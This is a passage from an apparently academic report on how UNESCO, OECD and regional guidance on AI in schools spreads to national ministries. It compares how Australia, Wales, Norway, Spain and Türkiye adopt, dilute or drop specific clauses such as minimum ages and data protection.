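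Whether 0.17 is high depends on what the two ministries were likely to cite anyway. Two EU countries will probably both cite EU data protection law, and this counts as much as if both cited an obscure evaluation of a pilot in one school. The shared evaluation would be much better evidence that one ministry had read the other's work. Length also distorts the score. If a short guideline cites five sources and a long handbook cites the same five among a hundred, the similarity is only 0.05. The score is also the same whichever ministry wrote first, so it can't show which one influenced the other.

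Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger (2026), in *Government policy documents across 185 countries largely cite Global North sources*, extended citation counting to a global scale. From Overton, a database of policy documents, they collected about 1.2 million documents that governments published between 2000 and 2024. These cite 3.5 million scholarly works and about 740,000 policy documents by governments, international organisations, think tanks and others. For each citation, they recorded whether the source came from the citing country or from abroad.

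In documents from African governments, only 13.2% of the policy sources cited were domestic, compared with 73% for a United Nations grouping of mostly Western European countries that also includes others such as Canada and Australia, but not the United States. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger also ranked countries by how often other governments cite them, using the H-index, the largest number *h* for which a country has *h* documents with at least *h* foreign citations each. The United States scored 44, the United Kingdom 32 and Germany 12. Thirty countries, most of them landlocked or among the world's poorest, did not appear in any other government's documents.

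One of their examples is a 2022 report by Indonesia's education ministry on reopening schools and recovering from the pandemic. Of its 53 citations to policy sources, nine were to the World Bank, six to the World Health Organization, five to UNICEF, and four each to the OECD and the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. None was to an Indonesian policy source.

This study covers all areas of policy, not just AI, but it provides a useful baseline. If an African ministry's AI guideline cites UNESCO heavily, that may reflect how the government writes policy in general and be only weak evidence of UNESCO's influence on its AI policy. The same number of UNESCO citations would be more surprising, and so better evidence, in a guideline from a government that mostly cites itself.

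The figures depend on which documents Overton holds. About 45% of the documents in the study are American, while 262 are Nigerian and 346 are Kenyan. Overton is also more likely to pick up a document if one already in the database cites it. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger therefore think the documents from poorer countries are a selective group, probably written for donors and other international readers. Such documents would naturally cite international organisations, so the true share of domestic sources in African policy may well be higher than 13.2%.

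Counting references also does not show how officials used the sources. An official can cite the OECD to look respectable, or base every paragraph on a neighbouring country's guideline without naming it. Ramirez-Ruiz and Senninger state that they did not measure how the sources affected policy.

### Searching for copied passages

Copied wording can reveal a source that officials left out of their references. The simplest software breaks each text into short runs of words and calculates the Jaccard similarity of the two sets, which is the number of runs they share divided by the number of different runs in total. For example, "AI must remain under human control" and "AI must remain under teacher control" each contain four runs of three words. They share two of the six different runs, so the score is 2/6, or 0.33. "People should have the final say over software" means much the same as the first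 sentence but scores 0 against it. This kind of software also can't detect reinterpretation, because two ministries that use the same sentence but mean different things by it score 1.

Researchers have mostly tried these methods on legal texts, where copying is common and the dates are clear. *Validation of automated dissimilarity in legal texts* (2024) tested several of them on trade agreements, from simple Jaccard scores to more elaborate language processing, to work out which countries write the rules and which copy them. It checked the results against problems that experts had set. In *Text as Policy*, a study of bills in American state legislatures, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues found that states that shared more text tended to be states that other evidence already linked, which suggests that copied wording can track real influence. The American Civil Liberties Union, a campaigning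 organisation, explains in *Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (2026) how it used text comparison to look for state AI bills that reuse language from model bills, including one from the software company Workday.

Copying may be less common in AI law than these examples suggest. *Patterns of Textual Similarity in U.S. State AI Legislation*, an analysis of more than 600 bills from 2017 to 2025, found little copying between states, mostly of definitions.

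School guidelines are harder to compare than bills because they are in many languages and their writers are freer to paraphrase. *Rewrite the News* (2026) suggests how much literal matching could miss. It found material from foreign agencies in 52% of the articles it examined from one news agency, STA, mostly as paraphrase or as sentences combined from several sources. Its method compares texts in different languages without translating them in full, and uses publication times to identify the likely source. The method would suit ministry guidelines if their dates were reliable, but officials often revise web pages without saying so. *U.S. State Guidance on AI in K-12 Education* (Memon, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) found no version history in 72% of the guidelines it examined.

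### Why likeness does not prove influence

Two ministries can publish similar guidelines without influencing each other if both are responding to the same event. ChatGPT reached almost every school system within months of its release. *Artificial Intelligence* (Bolger and Dennehy, 2025), an audit of policy in ten European school systems, connects the surge in discussion of generative AI in education to that launch and identifies plagiarism as a leading concern. Any ministry that runs exams would have worried about cheating whether or not UNESCO had published anything. Similar warnings in Wales and Slovakia are therefore weak evidence of who influenced whom, even if they appeared at about the same time.

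Two guidelines may also share a phrase because both took it from a third document. Bolger and Dennehy start their audit with the OECD's definition of an AI system and summaries of the main texts from UNESCO, the Council of Europe and the European Commission. Officials in all ten systems could have drawn on these same texts without reading each other's guidelines. In the United States, Memon and colleagues found that West Virginia's and Utah's guidelines both closely match a template from TeachAI, a nonprofit initiative, so the similarity between them doesn't show that either state copied the other.

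If Utah and West Virginia both took wording from a common source, their similar wording is weaker evidence that one state influenced the other. But a phrase that ten ministries all took from UNESCO is evidence that international guidance spreads, unless UNESCO's drafters had taken it from one of those ministries or from a company.

Shared details are better evidence of UNESCO's influence than shared concerns, which the arrival of ChatGPT could also explain. A ministry might decide on its own to protect pupils' data, but it would be unlikely to come up with UNESCO's twelve student competencies in the same four groups. Shared mistakes are even stronger evidence. A national guideline that cites UNESCO for a minimum age of 13 in the classroom almost certainly relied on the GCED Clearinghouse's launch text, which misstated UNESCO's age limit, or on something derived from it.

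Sometimes a ministry names its sources. Ireland published guidance on AI in schools in 2025, and Eurydice, the EU's information network on education systems, describes it as drawing on international best practice from UNESCO and the European Union. A named source is stronger evidence of borrowing than any similarity score, because it rules out coincidence. But a ministry might mention UNESCO even if it took very little from it, because the name lends authority to a policy that may be controversial at home. To find out how much Ireland took, a researcher would still have to compare the texts clause by clause.

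## How guidance reaches ministries

Irish officials named UNESCO as a source for their 2025 guidance on AI in schools. Many officials probably download such documents themselves. UNESCO, the OECD and regional bodies also promote their guidance to governments by asking for reports, training officials, bringing ministers together and testing fifteen-year-olds. These efforts reach different government offices, some of which have little to do with schools.

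### Reports and readiness assessments

All 193 states that belonged to UNESCO in 2021 approved its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, according to the UN Development Programme's *Bangladesh Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025). Each government writes its own periodic report on how it has followed up, and UNESCO has no penalty for reports that are late or too favorable. The duty to report may still have some effect, because officials must find out what their country has done, which can mean contacting the education ministry.

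Governments also asked UNESCO for a way to assess how ready they were at particular points in time. UNESCO responded with the Readiness Assessment Methodology, launched in Prague in December 2022. According to UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology*, the secretariat broke the Recommendation down into more concrete indicators with guidance from a panel of experts. The indicators cover legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technical dimensions. Those on education mostly concern what a country teaches about AI, such as which degrees its universities offer and whether courses cover ethics. Software that marks essays or flags pupils at risk of dropping out gets much less attention. Schiff found the same imbalance in national AI strategies.

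Chile was the first country to complete UNESCO's methodology. According to indicelatam.cl, UNESCO hired a Chilean consulting firm, Foresight, which worked directly with the science ministry and completed four phases in under a year. In May 2024 the government updated its national AI policy and sent an AI bill to Congress, and UNESCO presented both as following its recommendations. A more complete path from an international text to a national one is unlikely to be found. But Chile had published its first AI policy in 2021, before the methodology existed, so the government might well have revised it anyway. Because the work was done with the science ministry, it produced a general AI policy rather than a school guideline.

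Other countries have also put bodies outside the education ministry in the lead. In India, UNESCO worked with the electronics and IT ministry, with a law firm as implementing partner and support from an American foundation (UNESCO, 2026). The team consulted more than 600 people from government, universities, industry and civil society (Digital Watch, *AI Readiness Assessment Report highlights India's progress and gaps in ethical AI*). In El Salvador, UNESCO's partner was the national AI agency (Digital Watch, *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*). Education ministries in these countries may have contributed, but they would depend on other departments to act on most of the assessors' recommendations.

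The exact number of countries that have completed an assessment is hard to determine. When Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba were still finishing theirs, indicelatam.cl counted about 50 countries working with the methodology, 14 of them in Latin America. That figure counts countries that had started an assessment, whether or not they had finished. Bangladesh, Cambodia, El Salvador and India have since completed reports, and UNESCO (2026) announced the launch of one for Laos in January 2026.

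A finished report doesn't guarantee a policy either. According to the OECD policy database's entry for the *Cambodia AI Readiness Assessment (RAM) Report 2025* (2026), Cambodia still had no final national AI strategy and responsibility was somewhat fragmented between institutions, although the government was working on data protection and cybersecurity laws and AI ethics guidelines.

UNDP runs a separate series of assessments. *Reading AI Readiness Backwards* (UNDP, 2026) draws on 26 completed assessments, with 10 more under way, and explains that UNDP carried them out in response to government demand and its own priorities in each country. A small government could therefore host two UN teams asking similar questions. Since governments mostly volunteer, those that care least about UNESCO's principles are also the least likely to agree to an assessment.

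### Training the officials who write curricula

UNESCO's competency frameworks for students and teachers have reached ministries more directly, through seminars for policy-makers. *Human-centred AI competency development*, a set of slides by the UNESCO official Fengchun Miao, lists five two-day regional seminars between April 2024 and December 2025, most of them wholly or partly online. They trained more than 1,500 policy-makers from around 130 countries, an average of eleven or twelve per country. That is enough to give most ministries someone who knows the frameworks, but hardly enough to retrain a curriculum department.

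Miao also reports that over 50 countries were developing or completing national AI competency frameworks. *UNESCO's Digital Learning Week 2025*, from the UN's Department of Economic and Social Affairs, reports that UNESCO had supported 58 countries with such work since 2024. Neither figure distinguishes countries that have published a framework from those that have set up a committee. Miao's most concrete example is the Chinese province of Guangdong, which issued AI competency frameworks for students and teachers in March 2025.

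Miao writes that teachers don't use AI because they have more pressing work, they lack knowledge and support, and their schools' equipment is too old. Miao therefore first advises ministries to weigh AI against other priorities before promoting it to teachers. A ministry that did this and decided to spend the money on reading would be following UNESCO's guidance quite closely, but a researcher coding the ministry's documents for AI competencies would record an omission.

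UNESCO-ICHEI's *Understanding Trends, Activities, and Recommendations Regarding AI Integration in Higher Education* describes a micro-certification scheme for universities in Southeast Asia, from a higher education centre that works under UNESCO's auspices. Partner universities get a competency framework, open online courses and guidelines on certifying staff, and they may redesign, remix and tailor the courses. This resembles Acharya's localization, except that the foreign promoter planned for it from the start. This freedom makes the courses much easier to adopt, but lecturers in Vientiane and Manila could earn similar certificates for learning rather different things.

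### What ministers sign

Over 40 ministers joined UNESCO's first online meeting on generative AI in May 2023, as Sharing4Good (2023) reports, and they mostly compared problems. In 2025, ministers agreed on some broad directions, such as protecting educators' rights and designing AI to suit local languages. The following year some of them put their names to a text. On 8 September 2026, at UNESCO's Digital Learning Week in Paris, ministers and delegates of 23 countries adopted a statement on safeguarding education as a common good in the age of AI. According to 穆 (2026), in *联合国教科文组织在数字学习周发布《部长声明》*, an article in China Education Daily that cites UNESCO's website, they set eight priorities:

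1. Set public-interest conditions for using AI in education, so that authorities can audit systems and move data out of them.
2. Teach learners and teachers the digital, media and AI literacy to use AI critically.
3. Make teacher training a precondition for developing, deploying and using AI.
4. Promote AI that suits the age and development of children and adolescents.
5. Give priority to governing education data, including data that AI systems derive from what pupils and teachers enter.
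6. Make inclusive and multilingual design a firm requirement.
7. Try to assess the full cost of a system before adopting it, including connectivity, hardware, local adaptation, exchange-rate risk, teacher training and the cost of leaving.
8. Build the capacity to evaluate and monitor AI systems, and to stop using them when necessary.

Most of this list is more useful to an education ministry than UNESCO's seven steps from 2023, which largely depended on other departments. Ministries and school authorities buy software, so they can refuse a product that locks in their data. However, at least in the Chinese summary, the ministers commit to building evaluation capacity but only to trying to assess costs, and the list contains no deadline or budget.

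The 23 countries that have signed the more specific text about schools are about 12% of the 193 that approved the 2021 Recommendation on AI ethics. Finnemore and Sikkink tentatively put the tipping point at a third, which would be about 64 countries. The two counts aren't fully comparable, because every member state has a seat at the conference that votes on a recommendation, while only some send a minister to Digital Learning Week. The 170 countries that haven't signed didn't vote against the text. Still, far fewer governments have so far signed it than approved the general Recommendation, which passed unanimously.

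News reports differ on the details. *Países de Unesco se comprometen a vigilar el uso de IA* (Panamá América, 2026), a story from the Spanish news agency EFE, puts the number of countries at 25, including Brazil, the United Kingdom, Egypt and Honduras. It opens with the interests of minors, their cognitive development and the rights of teachers. The Chinese list mentions teachers as people to train but doesn't include their rights. Officials who relied on different accounts would therefore get somewhat different ideas of what ministers had promised.

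A week later UNESCO and Saudi Arabia opened a forum on the ethics of AI in Riyadh. There the head of the Saudi data and AI authority said that countries should share common principles but tailor policies to their own priorities and cultures, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). Few governments would object to this approach, and many could use it to justify changing or dropping almost any clause. Saudi Arabia, UNESCO and a research centre also announced a joint international declaration on ethical, safe and sustainable AI, as allAfrica's *Afrique* (2026) reports, adding to the guidance available to ministries.

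The weakness of ministerial meetings is that ministers leave office. China's vice-minister of education, Ren Youqun, told a conference in Beijing that countries should avoid AI projects that everyone rushes into and that lapse when the person in charge leaves. To prevent this, he proposed that countries write joint standards for teachers' use of AI and train teachers continually, according to *多国教育部长共议*, a China Youth Daily article on the conference (李 and 乔, 2026).

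### Regional strategies

Regional organisations adapt global guidance before passing it to ministries. The African Union, which has 55 members, endorsed a continental AI strategy in July 2024. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, describe the strategy as non-binding guidance that could prepare the ground for a binding instrument. Its drafters adopted some of the EU AI Act's language, but they grouped risks by kind instead of ranking uses of AI by how dangerous they are. The groups are environmental harm, faults such as bias and weak data protection, wider effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values.

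An education ministry that works from the African strategy will therefore find human rights addressed alongside the loss of local knowledge and data centres' water use. By July 2025, however, only 13 African countries had published an AI strategy or a draft policy, so Faveri and Bhasin's finding that national texts closely match continental ones does not cover most of the continent.

Education ministers from the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN approved three initiatives in 2026 covering AI, teacher development, research and student mobility up to 2030, according to SunStar's *Asean ministers adopt AI, teacher training initiatives*. The initiatives concern higher education, which leaves schools to other meetings. ASEAN still practises the non-interference that Acharya described, so it is unlikely to press a member that does nothing. The education ministers of APEC, an Asia-Pacific trade group that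 includes the United States, China and several Southeast Asian countries, meet separately, and APEC (2025) is their joint statement on closing educational gaps during digital transformation. A ministry in Hanoi or Manila can choose among ASEAN's, APEC's and UNESCO's texts, and will presumably pick whichever best fits what it already wanted to do.

### Turning advice into a score

The 2029 round of PISA, which will test media and AI literacy, gives the OECD a much stronger way to get a ministry's attention. Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029* reports that the round will cover more than 90 countries and economies, over twice the OECD's membership, and that the Australian Council for Educational Research will lead its development. The Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA)* explains that the OECD governs PISA and the participating countries pay for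 it. Because these governments pay to have their own education systems assessed, they find it hard to dismiss the results as foreign interference.

For PISA 2029, experts first define what a media- and AI-literate fifteen-year-old can do. Test writers then turn that definition into tasks, which will simulate social media and generative AI tools, according to Media & Learning's *PISA 2029 to assess students' Media and AI Literacy*. The OECD turns the answers into national scores and publishes them, and journalists ask ministers why neighbouring countries did better. A low score is embarrassing even for a minister who doesn't care about the subject, so nobody has to persuade the ministry that AI literacy matters.

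Recent events suggest this works. In the same week of September 2026 that 23 countries adopted the Paris statement, Euronews' *Calls for action in Europe as PISA results show fall* (2026) reported calls and pledges for action over a drop in reading and maths. The 2029 test is already having some influence. A Southeast Asian ministers' organisation has been explaining it to teachers in the region, for example in Wong's *Beyond Reading and Math* (2026). In November 2026, Euronews' *La UE prepara un certificado de 'alfabetización en IA' para menores* (2026) reported that the EU was planning an AI literacy certificate for fifteen-year-olds, the age group that PISA tests. PISA may not have prompted this, because the European Commission had already co-written a framework for AI literacy.

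A test score covers very little. A country could rank first even if its schools let software fail pupils without anyone checking and a company kept their data. OECD's *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy* presents the test as a way to find out whether students have had opportunities to learn these skills, but a score can't easily show where they learned them. Pupils with a good phone and parents who talk with them may do well even if their country's ministry has done nothing.

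The definition also comes from a small group. Six academics, all at universities in North America or Europe, and two OECD staff members wrote the first draft of the test's framework, *PISA 2029 Media and Artificial Intelligence Literacy (MAIL) Assessment Framework* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026). Participating countries commented on the draft, which is still preliminary. But commenting gives them less influence over the definition than writing it would, which matters especially because their governments will later have to explain their scores.

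Countries can also decline to take the AI literacy test. PISA has had a special subject in each round since 2012, and in 2018, when it was global competence, only 27 of the 79 participants gave their pupils the test. A ministry that expects a bad AI literacy score could make the same choice. Countries that take part in 2029 would get their first scores in 2030 if the OECD takes as long as it did for the 2025 round, whose first scores it published in September 2026.

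Another test will probably take place earlier. The International Association for the Evaluation of Educational Achievement (IEA) will repeat its study of computer and information literacy in 2028, with pupils aged 13 and 14. The European Commission said in an interview published by the IEA (2025) that the AI tasks will be part of computational thinking, which was optional for countries in 2023 and will be compulsory for participants in 2028. The Commission pays about 75% of the international costs for EU countries and some others, which makes it cheaper for them to take part.

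The two tests may lead countries to change their curricula in different ways. The IEA groups AI with computational thinking, although its tasks will also require pupils to assess AI tools critically. The OECD groups it with media literacy, and its analysts Piacentini and Vargas-Madriz, in *A Vision for Media and AI Literacy in the Digital Age*, justify the test largely by the spread of false and manipulated information. A ministry preparing for the IEA test might hire computing teachers, while one preparing for the OECD test might train history and language teachers, and both could report that they were teaching AI literacy.

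### When a ministry has the text but not the means

Any of these routes can bring a ministry guidance that it can't carry out. Senegal's minister for vocational training told the Beijing conference that only 5% of the country's institutions had adequate internet access, as 李 and 乔 report. Malawi's education minister, Bright Msaka, described a similar lack of electricity and teacher training, and warned that buying hardware would not be enough. Wider figures support the ministers, who had some reason to stress what they lacked at a conference full of donors and suppliers. Okolo and Raji cite estimates that 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide, and that 70% of children in low- and middle-income countries can't read and understand a simple text by the age of ten.

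Where no software marks essays, a ministry can promise human oversight in good faith because the promise requires almost nothing of it. The promise is harder to keep once the software arrives, when someone has to read the contract, find out whether the system works in the local language and decide when to switch it off. Cambodia would struggle to say whose job that is, because responsibility is spread across institutions and it has no final strategy. Tonga has a more specific plan and is redesigning its national teacher training framework to make AI literacy a core competency.

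Some governments try to make up for the shortage by buying equipment. Panama has announced that it will spend $26.6 million on 54,000 laptops (just under $500 each) for public-school teachers. The laptops have built-in AI that works offline, which directly addresses the connection problem, but they do less for the other two barriers on Miao's list, teachers' time and training.

This kind of decoupling between policy and practice looks the same on paper whether a poor ministry intended to follow the guidance it copied or wanted to look modern. How the ministry spends new funding can help distinguish the two. A ministry that appoints people to evaluate software probably intended to follow the guidance, whereas one that buys more tablets may have had other reasons for signing.

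### Norms that start in the South

Poorer countries also shape norms. In October 2023, at a forum in Chile, about twenty Latin American and Caribbean governments adopted the Santiago Declaration on ethical AI. They built on UNESCO's Recommendation and set up a working group to prepare a regional council on AI. Chile completed its readiness assessment before any richer country did, and UNESCO has since presented Chile and Uruguay as examples to the rest of the world.

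Education ministers from the BRICS countries, a group that includes Brazil, India, China and South Africa, signed a declaration in Brasilia in June 2025. According to D'Auria's *BRICS sign joint declaration on artificial intelligence in education*, ethical use of AI in basic education was one of its main commitments. The ministers also called for their own culture of assessing universities, one that gives more credit for teaching and for research with practical use. This proposal is not about AI, but it challenges the idea that organisations like the OECD should decide what counts as good performance.

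Hosting a meeting or signing a regional declaration doesn't prove influence. Better evidence would be an idea from the South that later appears in a global text. The seventh priority of the Paris statement, which concerns exchange-rate risk, may be an example. This risk matters when a ministry pays for software in dollars but collects taxes in a currency that might fall, so it worries Egypt or Honduras far more than a government that borrows and spends in euros. The drafting history would have to confirm who added the priority. The demand for multilingual design is weaker evidence, since small European countries want that too.

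Okolo and Raji point out that the OECD's principles and similar frameworks gained momentum without most African, Asian, Latin American and Caribbean countries taking part, and that the companies building the main models are mostly American or Chinese. A government can shape UNESCO's recommendations on AI and still have no say over the products its schools use.

In September 2026 UNESCO opened a global consultation on education and AI, with background papers on themes including procurement, the full cost of ownership, and digital and AI sovereignty. Downes (2026), a Canadian specialist in online learning, publicised it on 17 September in the post *Global consultation on education in the age of AI* because the deadline was so short. Responses were due four weeks later, on 15 October. A ministry with one official working on AI would have had to read the papers, consult its schools and reply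 in that time.

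## Which clauses governments keep and which they drop

In its 2023 guidance on generative AI, UNESCO asked governments for several measures that a reader can look for in a national text. They include protecting pupils' personal data, setting a minimum age for using a chatbot without an adult, and placing duties on the companies that provide the tools. UNESCO also wanted an official body to validate tools as ethically and educationally sound before schools used them, and people to stay responsible for decisions. It asked governments to train teachers and fund the training, protect local languages and a range of opinions, and review the technology's long-term effects.

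Australia and Wales each put their main national advice on generative AI in schools into one short text, so the two can be compared clause by clause. Norway and Spain have spread theirs over several pages and guides, so only some clauses can be judged, and for Türkiye hardly any can. All five systems are in OECD member countries. None is in Africa or Latin America, which limits how widely any explanation of the pattern applies.

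### What the OECD's surveys counted

Vidal, Vincent-Lancrin and Yun compared 18 countries and jurisdictions for the OECD's 2023 Digital Education Outlook and found that half had non-binding guidance by early 2024. In nine of the 18, including some with national guidance, schools set their own rules as long as they followed national data protection rules.

Seven governments discouraged pupils below a certain age from using generative AI, and seven encouraged teachers to use it. Only four told schools to use only approved tools, so UNESCO's demand for official validation had little support. Spain, which had no national guidance at the time, reported that its schools already did nearly everything the OECD asked about. It was the only country to report that schools allowed generative AI in some exams.

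Seventeen governments also named their policy priorities. All of them chose data protection, and 13 put it in their top three. Twelve chose bias, nine chose the possible loss of pupils' skills, and eight chose whether the tools' output suited their language and culture. Only Hungary chose the cost of tools. Each government could name at most five priorities, so a low count may only mean that governments ranked other concerns higher.

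In the 2025 survey of 23 European countries, Norway and Türkiye were among those reporting that their existing or planned strategies addressed generative AI. The two surveys do not establish a trend, because their samples overlap only in part and their questions differed. Neither covered a country in Africa or Latin America.

The OECD annex *Examples of country strategies and frameworks on generative AI in education* reports that governments mostly restricted particular tools or situations, such as exams, and preferred teachers' professional judgement to blanket bans. In June 2026, however, Norway announced a near-total ban for younger pupils.

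### Australia and Wales, clause by clause

Australia's education ministers published the Department of Education's *Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* in October 2023. It has six principles and 25 guiding statements, and ministers describe it as "aspirational in nature". The Welsh Government's *Generative artificial intelligence in education* is a web page of advice for schools, with links to templates and training. The table shows what happens to each UNESCO demand in both texts and quotes the deciding phrase.

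| UNESCO's demand | Australia | Wales |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | Adoption: "prohibit the sale of student data" | Adoption: pupils' data "must never be entered" |
| Minimum age for independent use | Omission | Dilution: age ratings "must be considered" |
| Duties on providers | Dilution: users "broadly understand the methods" | Adoption: chatbot providers "must comply with rules" |
| Official validation of tools | Dilution: "tested before they are used" | Dilution: "schools should undertake a DPIA" |
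| Human oversight | Adoption: teachers "retain control of decision making" | Dilution: outputs "are examined for accuracy and reliability" |
| Teacher training, with funding | Dilution: "access to clear and appropriate information" | Dilution: "Schools should support practitioners" |
| Local languages | Omission | Dilution: "be considerate of language" |
| Plural opinions | Adoption: "diverse ideas and perspectives" | Reinterpretation: "monitor outputs for any signs of bias" |
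| Review of long-term effects | Reinterpretation: a review "every 12 months" | Dilution: "understand emerging evidence" |

Nine of the 18 cells show dilution, five show adoption, and two, both Australian, show outright omission. Another reader might classify a few cells differently. For example, a reader who overlooked that Australia's testing clause makes nobody responsible for testing would count it as adoption.

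Adoption here means that the texts match, which does not prove that Australian officials followed UNESCO. A government taskforce released a draft for consultation in mid-2023, before UNESCO published its guidance on 7 September, and that draft already contained the clauses on privacy, human control and diverse perspectives. In the final version, ministers say they aligned with a UN development goal on education and Australia's own AI ethics framework, but they do not mention UNESCO's guidance.

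The weakest cells are those on validation and training. In Wales, a school that wants to use a tool should carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), a written analysis of what personal data the tool collects and what could go wrong. The DPIA covers privacy but not whether the tool helps anyone learn, and dozens of schools may end up assessing the same chatbot separately. The Welsh Government does more in practice than its advice suggests, because it supplies tools itself through Hwb, the national platform for schools. Its reply to the school inspectorate, *A new era*, lists Microsoft Copilot Chat and Adobe Express AI as already available, with Google Gemini to follow.

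Australian officials have also tried to fix their testing clause since 2023. Education Services Australia, a national agency, runs the National Product Expectations project, which is meant to tell developers what governments expect of AI products for schools. In *Study Buddy or Influencer*, a committee of the Parliament of Australia asked the government for faster progress on that project, an implementation plan, and more support for the framework, including funding.

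The Welsh Government first left schools to train teachers and build their confidence, with online materials to help. The inspectorate, Estyn, reported in October 2025 that keen individual teachers were driving most of the use of AI, and that support from and between the 22 local authorities was limited. The government then accepted that a national body should coordinate the training. The only sum the government mentions is £1.4 million over three years for computing and digital skills, including AI. Spread evenly, that is about £21,000 a year for each local authority, less than the cost of one teacher.

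Wales keeps less of the principle of human oversight than Australia does. Welsh officials write that generative AI cannot replace teachers, and they want people to check what it produces. They also list marking, feedback and reporting among the tasks it can support, but do not specify who decides the final mark. In Australia, teachers and school leaders remain accountable for any decision the tools support, and people affected can question it.

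Australia's ministers promised to review the framework within a year of publication and every year after, to keep up with the technology. This commitment is firmer than UNESCO's because it has a deadline and a responsible body, but it covers the framework itself and only indirectly AI's effects on education. Ministers endorsed the first review in June 2025, about twenty months after publication. The taskforce that wrote the framework also reviewed it, and reported that it was satisfied in the Australian Department of Education's *2024 Review of the Australian Framework for Generative Artificial Intelligence in Schools* (2025). Its work on learning outcomes had only reached the stage of scoping potential research. In August 2026, the web page for the department's *Australian Framework for Generative AI in Schools* still offered the 2023 text and that one review.

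Spain's *Guide on the use of artificial intelligence in education* (2024), from the education ministry's institute for technology and teacher training (INTEF), discourages tools that don't comply with the rules, according to the OECD's annex. This combines data protection with a modest form of validation. INTEF's separate guidance on teacher training, *Orientaciones para la integración de la IA en la formación docente* (2025), draws on UNESCO's 2024 competency framework for teachers. In Acharya's terms, INTEF grafted this guidance onto a Spanish framework for teachers' digital skills, which the ministry had approved in 2022, before ChatGPT, and which already covered ethical use of AI.

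In Norway, the closest equivalent to validation applies to online content in general. The education minister wrote in a February 2026 letter, published by the Norwegian parliament (Stortinget, 2026), that primary pupils should have access only to pre-approved content. Türkiye has a policy document and action plan for 2025–2029. The OECD's one-line description lists access to generative AI, ethics and capacity building among its subjects, which is too little detail to tell whether Türkiye adopted the clauses or diluted them.

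### The minimum age

UNESCO's age clause is a good test because it sets a specific minimum, recommending that children be at least 13 to use a chatbot without an adult. Euronews (2023) reported at the launch that the recommendation was a world first. UNESCO pointed out that ChatGPT already required users to be 13 and that people in several countries were arguing for 16. It wanted governments to "publicly deliberate" the right threshold, so a ministry had both to hold a debate and to choose an age.

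Many governments let companies set the age limits for AI tools. Vidal and colleagues found that in the seven systems with age limits, the limits often matched the tools' terms of use. OpenAI's terms at the time barred children under 13 and required a parent's permission for those under 18. The Flemish Community of Belgium and Japan asked schools to follow each tool's terms. A limit that follows a company's terms changes when the company changes the age in them, and ministers do not have to defend it.

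Wales works in much the same way. Its officials tell teachers to consider each tool's age rating and warn that some tools are only for over-18s. Depending on the chatbot, this may be stricter than UNESCO's limit for a class of fifteen-year-olds, or may not restrict them. The duty UNESCO gave to governments has passed to teachers, and vendors now set the age limit. I count this as dilution, though a stricter reader could call it omission because there is no Welsh limit to enforce.

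Australia's 25 statements do not specify a minimum age. The parliamentary committee noted in the Parliament of Australia's *Risks and responses* that some products set their own minimum ages.

In Spain the age limit for using AI tools comes from data protection law. CATEDU (2026), training material from an educational technology centre in the region of Aragon, gives teachers 14 as the main threshold, the age at which a Spanish child can consent to a company's use of personal data. Thirteen is the absolute minimum, and a tool's own terms may set a higher limit. To justify a limit, the material cites UNESCO on the risks to minors and its recommendation of age restrictions. Basing the limit on data protection law changes its meaning slightly, because a child old enough to consent to data processing is not necessarily old enough to use a chatbot unsupervised.

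Norway took longest and went furthest. In February 2024 the national education directorate, Udir, told schools in *Råd om kunstig intelligens i skolen* (2024) that practice, research and legislation would all lag behind the technology. Udir's *Kunstig intelligens i skolen* gave no age and relied on the general rule that teachers adapt all teaching to pupils' age and maturity. Its page on age-appropriate use, *Alderstilpasset bruk av KI*, has one heading on shielding the youngest pupils and another on whether there should be an age limit in school at all.

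By spring 2026, Norway's parliament had taken up AI in schools. A committee report from Stortinget (2026) includes a proposal that the government provide clear, age-adapted guidelines on AI, and demands for a secure test browser and more exams with limited aids. Reuters' *Norway imposes near ban on AI in elementary school* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, announced the near ban on 19 June. According to The Decoder's *Norway bans generative AI tools in elementary schools*, pupils in grades 1 to 7, aged 6 to 13, would generally not use AI from late August, and lower secondary schools would face restrictions.

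Norway's restriction, which headlines called a ban, takes the softer form of national recommendations. The government instructed the directorate to publish them, as Universal-Sci's *Norway to restrict primary school pupils' use of AI* reports. Older pupils may gradually experiment with AI if their teachers have had enough training. Norway thus makes teacher training a condition, which neither Australia nor Wales has done.

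Norway seems to have reinterpreted UNESCO's age limit rather than adopted it, even though the result is stricter than the original. A researcher coding the two texts might well record adoption, because the limits fall at about the same age. But UNESCO would let a ten-year-old use a chatbot with a teacher alongside, and the Norwegian government generally would not. UNESCO was also worried about children alone with software made for adults, whereas Støre said that uncritical use of AI makes pupils skip important steps in learning to read, write and do maths. The age of 13 appears in Norway's rule because that is when primary school ends.

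For Türkiye, the OECD's short description mentions no age limit, though one line could easily leave one out.

### Do clauses survive because the law already requires them?

Data protection is the one demand that both Australia and Wales adopted, and both governments had laws on it long before ChatGPT. Australian ministers refer schools to the Privacy Act of 1988. In the nine surveyed systems where schools wrote their own rules, ministries still required them to comply with national data protection rules but left the rest to the schools. Australia and Wales also kept copyright, another of UNESCO's concerns, which is likewise covered by statute in both countries.

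The Welsh clause on providers is more informative, because education ministries cannot easily instruct vendors. Welsh officials could write that chatbot providers "must comply" because the UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 already bound many of them. But a related law does not guarantee a firm clause. Australia passed its own Online Safety Act in 2021, yet its officials did not cite it in the framework and asked vendors only to help users "broadly understand" the tools.

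Two other cases count against this explanation. Welsh has had official status in Wales by law since 2011, yet officials only ask teachers to be considerate of language and to bear in mind that the tools work more readily in English. In Australia, the clause on diverse perspectives survived although ministers cite no statute to support it. Existing law appears to help a clause survive, most clearly when officials cite it, but a clause can survive without it.

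Countries with no data protection law would provide the strongest test of this explanation. It would be much stronger if their ministries dropped the privacy clause, and much weaker if they kept the clause and attached a real duty to it. Cambodia would be a sensible place to look, since it was still preparing its data protection law when UNESCO assessed it.

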